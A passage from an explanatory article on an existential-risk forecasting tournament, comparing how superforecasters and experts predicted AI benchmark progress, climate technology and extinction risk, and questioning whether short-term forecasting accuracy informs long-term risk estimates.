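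Human survival to 2100 would not settle the main disagreement. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by then at 1 per cent and the experts put it at 6 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.05 to 1.

### Scoring the forecasters

The tournament also included short-term questions, so the organisers could check whether people who predict the near future well hold different views about extinction. The results for the first 38 questions appeared in 2025, and the institute summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

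| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields,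 so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

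These results support extrapolation, but only over three years or less. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Until a catastrophe occurs, a rule that always predicts there won't be one will score almost perfectly.

Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of a biological catastrophe, while accepting that its forecasts aren't necessarily correct. They may well be the best available, but nobody has shown that skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction. A superforecaster's record is therefore little reason to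 prefer an estimate of 1 per cent to one of 6 per cent.

Forecasters don't seem to have fully corrected their view since then. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This suggests that capability is growing faster than informed people expect, which gives governments less time than they may have planned for. But benchmarks don't measure whether people are becoming more careful, or whether laws are arriving sooner or later than anyone predicted. To test the gap argument, forecasters would also have to predict restraint, for instance how many months will pass between the first sign of a new danger and a rule that companies must obey.

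The tournament's questions about nuclear and biological weapons come closest to this topic, because whether anyone uses a weapon depends on restraint as well as technology. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether nuclear weapons will have caused significant casualties by then.
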